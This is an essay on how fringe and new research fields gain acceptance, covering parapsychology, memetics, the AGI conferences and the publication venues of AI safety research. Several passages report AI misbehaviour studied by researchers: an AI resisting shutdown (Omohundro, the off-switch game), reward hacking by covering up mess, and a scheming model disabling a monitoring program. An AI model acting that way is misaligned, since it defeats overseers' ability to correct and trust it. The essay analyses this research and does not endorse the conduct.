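Many parapsychologists believe they already have the evidence for psychic powers. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* cites many supportive studies and presents replication as the central issue. It also cites research in which participants who believed in psychic powers did better on tests of them. On this view, an experimenter's expectations may matter too, so a sceptic may fail to find an effect that a believer would find.

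The suggestion that a sceptic's presence can suppress a psi effect isn't absurd, because experimenters' expectations do affect ordinary psychological experiments. But if it is true, no failed replication by a sceptic can count against the effect. Kekecs and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including believers in the design, and Bem took part in the process.

Others say the difficulty is what psychologists are willing to consider. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* places Bem's work in a long tradition of research on consciousness and the nature of reality, and suggests that psychologists could learn from the controversy instead of treating it as an accident. American parapsychologists tell each other stories of colleagues whose careers suffered because of their interests.

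Hostility probably kept people and money away from parapsychology. Utrecht closed its parapsychology laboratory in the early 1990s, and the journal moved to Edinburgh and then Stockholm before it closed. The Edinburgh registry took 13 years to attract almost a hundred studies. Yet parapsychologists belonged to the AAAS, held some university posts and occasionally published in major journals.

Weak results explain more of parapsychology's failure to gain acceptance. A small field with a strong, repeatable effect could have invited its critics to watch, but parapsychology's effects tended to shrink or disappear as the controls improved. Walleczek and colleagues, who are interested in unconventional research, write that the field has not progressed beyond its exploratory phase in over a century. They also note that no accepted theory explains how a mind could receive information from the future.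 They were unimpressed by a meta-analysis by Patrizio Tressoldi and Lance Storm that found an overall psychic effect, because about 40% of the studies in it had not been peer reviewed.

Some parapsychologists have adopted the reforms that followed Bem's paper. *Stage 1 Registered Report* (Tressoldi and Storm, 2021) presents a plan for a meta-analysis of more than forty years of ganzfeld experiments, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to perceive a distant picture. Registering the plan can stop the analysts from changing their methods to suit the results, but it can't correct any flaws in the original experiments.

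### The *Journal of Memetics*

The zoologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people copy from each other, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He argued that evolution requires only a replicator, which need not be a gene but must be copied with variations, some of which survive better than others. A tune might spread because it is easy to remember, even if it doesn't benefit the people who hum it.

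The idea of the meme was popular long before it had a journal. Jesiek (2003), in *Betwixt the Popular and Academic*, traces it through popular science books, *Wired* magazine and an internet newsgroup, and considers this order unusual for an academic field. The anthropologist Robert Aunger notes that "meme" caught on rather than the biologist E. O. Wilson's rival term, "culturgen", which is harder to say.

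In 1997 a group of researchers founded the *Journal of Memetics – Evolutionary Models of Information Transmission*. They published it only online because a print journal on such a specialised and controversial subject would have been difficult to sustain. In their first editorial, they said they hoped it would help make memetics an accepted scientific discipline. Dawkins, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Hull, and the psychologist Susan Blackmore joined the advisory board. The journal helped organise a symposium in 1998, and a conference at King's College, Cambridge, followed in 1999. Memetics therefore had prestigious supporters and places to recruit, and Frickel and Gross would expect both to help.

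It did not have many results. At the Cambridge conference, Hull told memeticists to "stop talking about Memetics and start doing it". One of the journal's editors, Bruce Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, spelled out what doing it would involve:

1. **A conclusive case study.** Researchers should show that people copy something accurately through a long, unbroken chain, and that particular features make some versions more successful. Edmonds suggested nursery rhymes, or legal phrases that lawyers reuse word for word because a court has already upheld them.
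2. **A theory of when to use memes.** If someone tells a friend which bus goes to Manchester, the information spreads because it is true and useful. People will also check the timetable instead of relying on a long chain of friends. A theory should predict when thinking of an idea as spreading for its own sake explains more than this.
3. **A simulation.** Simulated individuals should behave in a believable way and begin to imitate each other without the programmer building imitation in. The copied patterns should then evolve.

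Edmonds deliberately chose modest tasks. Memeticists had been trying to explain religion and consciousness before they had explained a nursery rhyme.

The journal closed in 2005 because it received too few good submissions. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) reports that it had published 41 original studies, about five a year. In the last issue, Edmonds argued that memetics in the narrow sense, which depends on a close analogy between memes and genes, had failed. As quoted in the blog post *Memetics is Dead but What’s the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), Edmonds thought that much of memetics only redescribed familiar things in new words, and that being able to describe something as a meme does not show that it behaves like a gene. Researchers continued to build evolutionary models of culture, but under other names and in other journals.

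Edmonds also plotted how often papers in Google Scholar mentioned memetics, and the number seemed to fall sharply after 2001. Tim Tyler, a defender of memetics, repeated the search in 2008 and found that the number of mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He attributed the difference to Google Scholar not having indexed the newest papers when Edmonds made the plot. The correction is fair, but it does not weaken Edmonds's main argument, because a paper can mention memetics without discovering anything.

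### Blackmore's defence

Blackmore had more at stake than most, having given up a university post in 2001. In the lecture *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore (2005) considered whether the idea was wrong or untestable, whether its implications frightened people, and whether researchers were doing memetics under other names.

In *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, Blackmore (2010) argues that nobody should expect memes to work like genes, because Dawkins gave both as examples of replicators and did not base memes on an analogy with genes. Genes have had about four billion years to evolve an accurate copying system, while memes have had a few million at most. She therefore sees no problem in memes lacking clear boundaries or being copied badly, as long as people copy them well enough for culture to accumulate.

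This answers critics who reject memes because nobody has found a cultural equivalent of DNA, but it does not meet Edmonds's first challenge, to show that memetics explains something. Blackmore describes one attempt, in which she and two colleagues tried to test whether the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is good at getting itself copied or merely famous. They let children aged four to eight play it and three other symphonic openings by pressing keys, and predicted that the children would play the Beethoven most. The experiment failed because every child old enough for the task already knew the music. Blackmore mentions more successful studies, on replicating text on the internet and on competing musical notations, but concedes that there was "no thriving science of memetics".

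### The rival without a journal of its own

Chvaja compares memetics with gene-culture coevolution, which also began in the 1970s and also treats culture as evolving. Its founders worked in population genetics and anthropology, and they built mathematical models of when people do better by learning from others than by working things out alone. Later researchers tested the models' predictions. In laboratory experiments, for example, participants copied the more successful people they could observe, and copied the majority when everyone was equally successful. The theory also explains why many adults descended from cattle farmers can digest milk. People adopted dairying through culture, and dairying then favoured a gene for digesting lactose.

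Memeticists spent much of their effort debating what a meme is. Some placed memes in the brain, while others said they were objects and behaviour outside it. Chvaja attributes this debate to the theory's origin in Dawkins's work on selfish genes. If memes are replicators that spread for their own benefit, researchers need to know what is being copied. Gene-culture theorists did not assume replicators, so they could study a habit without first deciding where it was stored. Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it, which doesn't prove that the theory is true. But gene-culture theory, the more popular of the two, did give researchers experiments to run.

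Hostility is a poor explanation for memetics' failure, because gene-culture coevolution fared better despite facing the same anthropologists who disliked any evolutionary account of culture. Isolation from other academics is also unconvincing, since the memetics journal's advisers included Dawkins and Dennett. Memeticists did lack a steady supply of students, and several enthusiasts worked outside universities. One writer said he could risk writing a popular book on memes because he had no academic career to lose. But even with better funding, memeticists would not have known which experiments to do. They founded a journal while still disagreeing about their basic object of study, and Kuhn would have expected little to come of it.

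### The AGI conferences

By the early 2000s, most AI researchers worked on specific tasks such as recognising speech. Many avoided talking about human-level intelligence, partly because earlier promises had embarrassed the field. Ben Goertzel and a few others wanted to make it a goal again. They met at a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and then planned a conference that would be open to non-academics. Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, hoped the conference would play a major role in "crystallizing AGI as a coherent and critical field of research".

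The first conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008 and accepted 49 papers, which the academic publisher IOS Press printed as proceedings. The organisers of AGI-09 limited attendance to 150. Goertzel (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that the committee received 67 submissions and accepted 33 as full papers and another 13 as position papers. This was 69% of submissions, when the leading machine learning conferences accepted about a quarter. A new conference needs papers, and a committee that wants to include many approaches has reason to accept more of them, but few hiring committees would have been impressed by a paper accepted at that rate.

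The organisers also founded the open-access *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2009. The conference still meets every year, and Springer now publishes its proceedings.

AGI has since become an explicit goal of some of the world's largest technology companies, but the conference had a small part in this. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel in the early 2000s, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build such a system. OpenAI followed in 2015. These companies could spend more on computers and staff than any academic society could, and their researchers mostly published at general venues. Researchers at Google presented the transformer design at NIPS in 2017. OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples, at NeurIPS in 2020. Both groups had to show reviewers only that their systems worked better than earlier ones, not that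 AGI was a sensible goal.

The AGI conference had links to this work. The encyclopedia entry *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Peter Norvig among its past speakers, and the main American AI society sponsored some of the meetings. But a famous researcher can give a talk there and still send their group's best papers to NeurIPS, where they will do more for students' careers. The original hostility weakened once general conferences were full of systems that could do many things.

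The dedicated AGI conferences lacked the results that changed people's minds. Many participants worked on cognitive architectures, which combine separate components for memory, reasoning and planning, or on mathematical theories of ideal agents. Large neural networks made faster progress. Lack of money may have contributed, since nobody at a meeting of 150 people could have afforded to train GPT-3. But it can't be the whole explanation, because investors funded neural networks after they had begun to win contests on ordinary benchmarks.

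The AGI conference series did publish arguments that came without benchmark results. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", in the 2008 proceedings, argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself from being switched off. The paper had no experiment, and a machine learning conference would probably have rejected it at the time. It became one of the standard references in AI safety. The conference gave the paper an audience and a permanent record that others could cite, although Omohundro could have reached some of the same readers by posting it online.

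The journal also published work on questions of definition. In 2019 it published a long article on how to define artificial intelligence by Pei Wang, one of the conference's founders, and then a special issue of replies by other researchers. By 2024 the general conferences were accepting such papers too. That year ICML published a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers for defining levels of AGI.

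## AI safety research at the mainstream machine learning conferences

Omohundro presented his argument about AI drives at a small conference, but many other people who worried about advanced AI in the 2000s published online or through their own institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote mostly on blogs. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum where researchers came to gather to discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Few university researchers joined them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra, the interpretability researcher, compared academics' attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion.

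### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, posted a paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Most of them worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and said very little about superintelligence. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office, and they used it to explain five problems:

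1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. Reward hacking: a robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess covers the mess up.
3. Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every decision, so the robot must learn from a little feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
4. Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
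5. Distributional shift: habits that were safe in the office may be dangerous in a factory.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects several of these problems to older arguments about existential risk. Negative side effects resemble the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and scalable oversight is a modest version of supervising a superintelligence. A researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still work on reward hacking and test a solution in a video game. Frickel and Gross would call this framing, because it presented the ideas as problems that machine learning researchers already cared about.

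The paper contained no major new result and remained a preprint, but it was influential. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the field's literature, used it as one of 11 influential papers from which to begin following references. At least two of the other ten were also preprints.

Other researchers soon got similar ideas through peer review. In January 2015, researchers from MIRI and Oxford had presented "Corrigibility", a paper on how to design an AI that would not resist being switched off, at an AAAI workshop. Two years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley addressed part of this question in "The Off-Switch Game", a paper at IJCAI, a large international AI conference.

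In the game, a robot considers an action that has value *u* to a human. Only the human knows *u*, which may be negative. The robot can act immediately, which is worth E[*u*], the average of *u* over the robot's uncertainty. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. A rational human will allow the action only if *u* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is at least as much as either other option. For example, if *u* is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5.

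The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only while it is unsure what the human wants. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, and if the human often makes mistakes, it may do better to ignore the human. Reviewers could check these results without having an opinion about superintelligence.

In the same year, Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" at NIPS. They trained game-playing programs and simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn its language models into ChatGPT. This probably did more to legitimise alignment research than any workshop, because companies needed the technique whatever they thought about long-term risks.

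### Workshops, listed topics and position papers

Safety researchers also organised regular workshops at the general conferences. SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI both began in 2019, and NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety in December 2022. By then, the NeurIPS call for papers listed AI safety, alongside fairness and privacy, as an example under the social aspects of machine learning. ICLR's 2025 list of subject areas put alignment first in a similar group. Conferences use these areas to match papers with reviewers, so having a topic on the list improves an author's chance of getting a reviewer who knows the subject.

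ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025, giving researchers a place to publish arguments that had neither an experiment nor a theorem. Google DeepMind's proposal for levels of AGI appeared in the ICML track. For a position paper on alignment in the NeurIPS track, Hua Shen and colleagues analysed more than 400 papers. They argued that researchers should study together how to adapt AI to people and how to help people understand, criticise and adapt to AI.

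A position track suits authors who want the field to do something differently. It is less useful to someone who has found a puzzle about how an ideal agent would reason but has no recommendation to make. That person still has to prove a theorem for the main track or publish elsewhere.

### The alignment track at AAAI

AAAI went further and gave alignment its own track at its early 2025 meeting in Philadelphia, with papers due the previous August. The accepted papers filled one 586-page issue of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025), which would be about 65 papers at nine pages each.

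The 2026 track was probably larger. Submission numbers in the programme for January 2026, AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), go as high as 696. If AAAI numbered submissions consecutively, the track received at least that many, though some may have been abstracts that never became papers. AAAI's main track received nearly 29,000 submissions that year, of which about 23,000 were reviewed, so alignment was still a small part of the conference. One session included talks on detecting flawed reasoning, on reporting harms from general-purpose AI, and on whether governments could detect companies splitting up their computing to avoid regulation. The last two would have been unusual subjects at a machine learning conference ten years earlier.

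AAAI (2026) lists ten areas for the third track, in Montréal in February 2027. They include oversight of AI systems that do AI research, and whether and how measurements change if a model detects that it is being tested. Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, chairs the track with his colleague Mitchell Gordon. The organisers want the conference to treat these areas as fundamental research "on the same level" as work on AI's capabilities.

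The track has its own reviewing criteria. Reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a central problem in making AI safe and aligned, and whether it discusses earlier approaches from alignment research. A new perspective or analysis can count as novelty, even without a new method. Reviewers also consider how well the authors evaluated their approach and whether they offer a study, dataset or tool that others can build on. These criteria should help authors whose work would puzzle a general reviewer, though a purely conceptual paper may still do badly on the last two.

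AAAI does not transfer papers between its alignment track and its main track, so authors must choose one. The alignment track's reviewers are more expert but also more likely to share the field's assumptions. An author who mainly wants to know whether an argument convinces outsiders would learn more from the main track.

### Where safety papers appear, and who writes them

Two studies published in 2025 used publication statistics to describe the peer-reviewed part of the field. For one of them, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers found through 11 influential ones. They read the 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

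Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest group was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. The two researchers concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable and should not be defined by existential risk.

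The result depends heavily on the search. A search for "robust" returns a great deal of work on noisy data, some of it by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as belonging to AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a more selective forum connected to it, though they acknowledge that some communities treat these as their main places for discussion. They also searched too early to include most work on large language models. Their review shows that conferences and journals already accepted many kinds of safety research in 2023, but not how much of the work on existential risk had reached them.

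Roytburg and Miller used a larger and more recent sample. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and the main conferences on language processing. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They searched for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias, and then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442:

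| Terms matched | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Safety-only papers made up about 2.8% of the papers these venues published. At least three quarters of the 6,442 safety and ethics papers must have appeared at general conferences, because the three specialised venues in the sample, including FAccT, published only 1,603 papers in total.

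Roytburg and Miller mainly asked whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group, and call the divide a schism. They classified each author by the terms in all of that author's papers, and 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had matched terms from both fields. Their percentages are consistent only if the 83.1% excludes every collaboration involving one of these mixed authors. For every 100 collaborations between a safety-only and an ethics-only author, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within one group.

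Authors who stick to one subject do collaborate within their own field more often than random pairing would predict, which is only about half the time. But the figure leaves out half of the regular authors, the ones most likely to connect the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two groups, and concluded that the connection was fragile. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. A clearer sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

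Neither study shows who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence, but they acknowledge that researchers may read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

### Three reasons for not publishing

In *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, Krueger (2023) described conversations with safety researchers who worked outside both universities and the large AI companies. When Krueger urged them to submit their work to machine learning conferences, they objected that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

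Krueger called this a "stylized" account of a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common the reasons were. Krueger replied to the first reason that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. People who gave the second reason, Krueger said, could learn or hire someone. Krueger saw the third reason as a problem of incentives and suggested that funders should pay only people who produced work others could follow.

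Krueger also suggested, cynically, that avoiding formal publication protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested has to talk to them. Several commenters found this implausible. Forum posts are free to read, and an author who publishes only there risks losing credit to someone who writes the idea up as a paper. The simpler explanation is that formatting papers and answering reviewers are tedious. Krueger replied that the effect could exist without anyone intending it.

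The comments contain a better argument for Krueger's position, which is that publication is a public good. The author does most of the work while other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The commenter, who wrote for both forums and peer-reviewed venues, also thought that people often believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work is incomplete or duplicates something they haven't read. The interpretability researchers who overlooked earlier work on activation patching are a good example.

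Another commenter, who worked on alignment and neuroscience, replied that for some projects, getting a paper into a machine learning conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more. The commenter argued that safety researchers with university jobs were already explaining the field to their colleagues, so good ideas would reach the rest of machine learning anyway. The commenter discussed their own work directly with neuroscientists, and thought more of them knew about it than would have read it in a journal. Both commenters relied on experience and had no data on how much time a submission takes or how often it leads to useful criticism.

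I think the value of presenting AI safety research at mainstream machine learning conferences depends on whether outsiders could use or correct it. Thousands of people at NeurIPS could find a mistake in an experiment on a language model. Far fewer could find one in a theory of how an idealised agent should reason about copies of itself, and most of them may already read the forums where such theories are discussed.

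### Careers, recruits and trust

The career argument is strongest for people without a doctorate or a well-known employer. One commenter on Krueger's post described showing LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't connect the article to code or mathematics and couldn't tell whether it was even wrong. A conference paper gives such readers a reason to try to understand the work. Conference papers also matter to anyone who might later want a university post.

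Conferences may matter less for recruiting students. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. But MATS attracts people at the start of their careers. An established specialist in statistics or computer security is unlikely to apply to a training programme, but might become interested in safety research after seeing a paper at a conference they already attend.

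Transformer also argues that safety researchers gave up the public trust that comes with academic science. It cites a Pew survey in which a large majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey was about scientists in general, so it doesn't show that people would trust a safety researcher more for having published at ICML. Peer review probably has more influence on officials and their advisers, who can't check technical claims themselves and need some way to decide which to take seriously.

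To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. An ICML committee, by contrast, will consider a paper from an unknown researcher, though its decisions may be noisy.

### How much delay does a conference cause?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "Three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. When a team tests the newest models, companies may replace those models before reviewers finish reading the paper. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers.

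The alignment track schedules in AAAI's calls for papers are close to Hobbhahn's estimate. For the 2025 meeting, the decision date comes from the call's main track schedule.

| Meeting | Papers due | Decision | Days to decision | Days to meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 15 August 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 116 | 194 |
| January 2026 | 1 August 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 99 | 172 |
| February 2027 | 21 August 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 101 | 179 |

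The true delay can be longer, because authors must also wait for the deadline and resubmit elsewhere if their paper is rejected.

Readers don't have to wait for the conference if a paper is posted as a preprint. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a conference meets, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter. The delay is therefore a weak reason not to submit original research to a conference. The remaining drawback is the time authors spend on formatting, responding to reviewers and resubmitting.

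Gleave concluded instead that preprints reduce the incentive to publish at conferences. If a researcher's reputation depends on how many people share a paper online, reviewers' approval adds little to it. This is truer for people at well-known organisations than for unknown authors, who may need a conference acceptance to get strangers to look at their work.

Several people who replied to Krueger recommended arXiv as a compromise. One machine learning researcher agreed that conference reviewing was "atrocious" but found LessWrong posts even harder to understand than academic papers, and pointed out that authors could write a proper paper and just post it on arXiv. Another commenter had turned two pieces of forum work into preprints and thought the result was worth the major rewriting and expansion that both needed. A preprint gives authors the benefits of writing clearly and discussing earlier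 work, but without referees.

### What reviewers reward

Some critics object to the kind of research that conferences encourage. In the discussion of Krueger's post, the commenter who worked on neuroscience complained that academics chase fashionable subjects, exaggerate their originality and split results into too many papers. Another commenter disliked the pressure to choose small problems with clear solutions over bigger, more important ones. Both complaints apply to machine learning in general, but they matter more for AI safety if its most important questions are still vague.

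A reviewer with little time can easily check whether a method improves a score. "Safetywashing", which Richard Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2024, shows how this can mislead. They compared many language models and found that scores on several popular safety benchmarks correlated closely with the models' general abilities. A company that trained a larger model could therefore report progress on safety without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety benchmarks measure what a model's general ability doesn't already predict.

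NeurIPS had given authors a reason to pursue high benchmark scores, and it also published the criticism of those scores. A researcher who avoided the conference would have missed a large audience of benchmark designers, the people best placed to respond.

Reviewers' unfamiliarity with alignment research is a separate problem. The neuroscience commenter compared alignment with climate modelling, where specialists need technical language that outsiders can't follow, and thought the field would suffer if people stopped doing work that was hard to explain. But other climate modellers review such work for journals. The comparison is therefore a better argument for specialist reviewing, which AAAI's alignment track tries to provide, than for avoiding peer review.

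### AI scheming and the apes who learned to sign

In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute posted "Lessons from a Chimp", a paper that compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI is scheming if it secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her signs from American Sign Language. When Washoe saw a swan, she reportedly signed "water" and "bird". Some people believed she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University began a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first he thought Nim was producing simple sentences. After studying video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs the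 teachers had just made. Terrace published this in 1979, and funding for ape language research largely disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked a clear theory of what they were testing and described models in terms that implied human motives. Some experiments also lacked good controls. For example, if researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and it disables a monitoring program, they need to repeat the test without "at all costs" to learn whether the model is scheming or just following instructions.

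The paper partly blamed the researchers' isolation. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it said that most claims of this kind came from a "tight-knit community" of overlapping authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, which created a constant risk of bias and groupthink. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, explained that its authors were asking for more rigour because they took the danger seriously.

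The history of ape research only partly supports the idea that mainstream publication would help. The Gardners described Washoe's signing in 1969 in *Science*, one of the most prestigious and widely read journals, but its referees could judge only the written report. The claims collapsed when an insider who had hoped to confirm them examined the recordings. This suggests that safety researchers should publish complete transcripts, prompts and code, wherever the paper appears.

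The comparison with chimpanzee research has limits. Raising a chimpanzee takes years, while a sceptic can often repeat a language model experiment within days, with one sentence of the prompt changed. Errors should therefore be easier to find, if the company still offers the same model to outsiders. The criticism also concerns only the strength of the evidence in a set of early papers. It doesn't show that models don't scheme, because a badly controlled experiment can still reach a correct conclusion.

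AI companies can also be biased toward reassuring findings. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its harms. Some of the studies most relevant to scheming need access that only companies have. The researchers who run them may be inclined to see scheming, while their employers may prefer that they publish something reassuring. Outside reviewers could help with both problems, but only if the companies let the researchers submit the work.

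### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

Summerfield and colleagues posted their paper on arXiv a few months before a rule change that might have kept it out. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Review at a workshop would generally not be enough. Ordinary research papers don't need prior review.

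arXiv now requires review articles to come with proof that they passed peer review, because of the number of papers written with AI. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". It described the rule as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. arXiv had never officially promised to accept review articles, but moderators used to let through those that seemed valuable, often by well-known researchers.

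For position papers, the rule removes the compromise that Krueger's commenters recommended. Before November 2025, someone with a new argument about AI risk could write it up carefully and have it on arXiv within days. Now a journal or conference must accept the paper first, which takes at least three months through the AAAI alignment track. Hobbhahn's complaint about delay is therefore much stronger for position papers than for experiments.

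The arXiv restrictions on position papers also make the position tracks at ICML and NeurIPS more important. In 2024, acceptance there could be a bonus for a paper already on arXiv, but it is now one of the main ways to get a position paper posted. Safety workshops have lost some of their value because a position paper accepted only at a workshop still can't be posted.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably have fallen under the rule. It surveyed earlier work, argued for a research agenda and suggested experiments, and no conference had accepted it. Moderators might have made an exception or classified it as research, but its authors couldn't have counted on that.

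Authors can still post such papers elsewhere. Stanford Libraries, for example, offers Stanford authors a repository that gives preprints a permanent identifier. But people who browse arXiv every morning won't see papers posted there, and researchers without a university may have no similar service. LessWrong is still open to everyone, so the rule may push some conceptual work back to the forums it had begun to move beyond.

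arXiv has tightened its rules further since then. In July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. On 1 October arXiv began limiting how often anyone in any field can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that it had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

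According to Avasthi (2026), arXiv allows two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Avasthi objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science people can share. Researchers who use AI may get from one result to the next in days. Avasthi also thinks arXiv is accidentally turning itself into a journal. But arXiv's moderators check only whether a paper is suitable for the site. They don't referee it or tell its author what is wrong with the argument, so an author whose position paper they reject gets no useful criticism until a conference or journal reviews it.

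## AI safety's own proceedings and journal

Even before arXiv stopped taking unreviewed position papers, researchers with a conceptual argument about alignment had few places to get it reviewed. Most posted it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and hoped that someone qualified would reply. In 2024 the organisers of ILIAD, a small mathematical conference, began offering these authors peer review. By October 2026 their experiment had led to an archival journal that takes submissions from anyone.

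### The ILIAD proceedings

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley, California, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers reported on the papers that came out of it in *Proceedings of ILIAD: Lessons and Progress*. They thought that safety research at machine learning conferences leaned heavily towards experimental work on near-term problems, partly for good reasons, and that abstract and long-term work still lacked a good venue. They had also heard academics call alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, and alignment researchers call academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. They saw substantial truth in many of these complaints and hoped a shared venue would help both groups.

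Several people warned the ILIAD organisers that proceedings would be an enormous amount of work. The organisers had little experience of reviewing, and the proceedings weren't their main job. They published nine workshop papers more than eight months after the conference. By comparison, AAAI's alignment track reaches decisions on several hundred papers in a little over three months.

ILIAD's organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. Random assignment is quick and prevents friends from choosing each other's work, but ILIAD covered such different subjects that people often reviewed papers outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to hold every paper to the same standard. A referee who doesn't know a subject can still judge whether a paper is clear, but will probably miss a subtle error in a proof or an earlier paper with the same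 result. The first proceedings therefore provided little of the expert criticism that the forums lacked.

The organisers judged the overall quality of the submissions to be good, but were more encouraged by the number, which had been their main worry. Authors risked very little by submitting, because the organisers treated the proceedings as non-archival and let them publish the same paper elsewhere before or afterwards.

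### Paid reviews and reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper. The editor decided which reviews were excellent.

The organisers also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a summary of the reviewers' conclusions in 150 to 500 words that appears beside the author's own abstract. They thought that confidential review wasted most of the reviewers' effort, because readers learn only that the paper was good enough to accept. ICLR's public reviews tell readers much more, but readers have to work through a long conversation in which the authors may already have fixed the problems raised at the start. The organisers told the writers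 of reviewer abstracts to describe a paper's particular faults rather than call it strong or weak, and to let readers judge.

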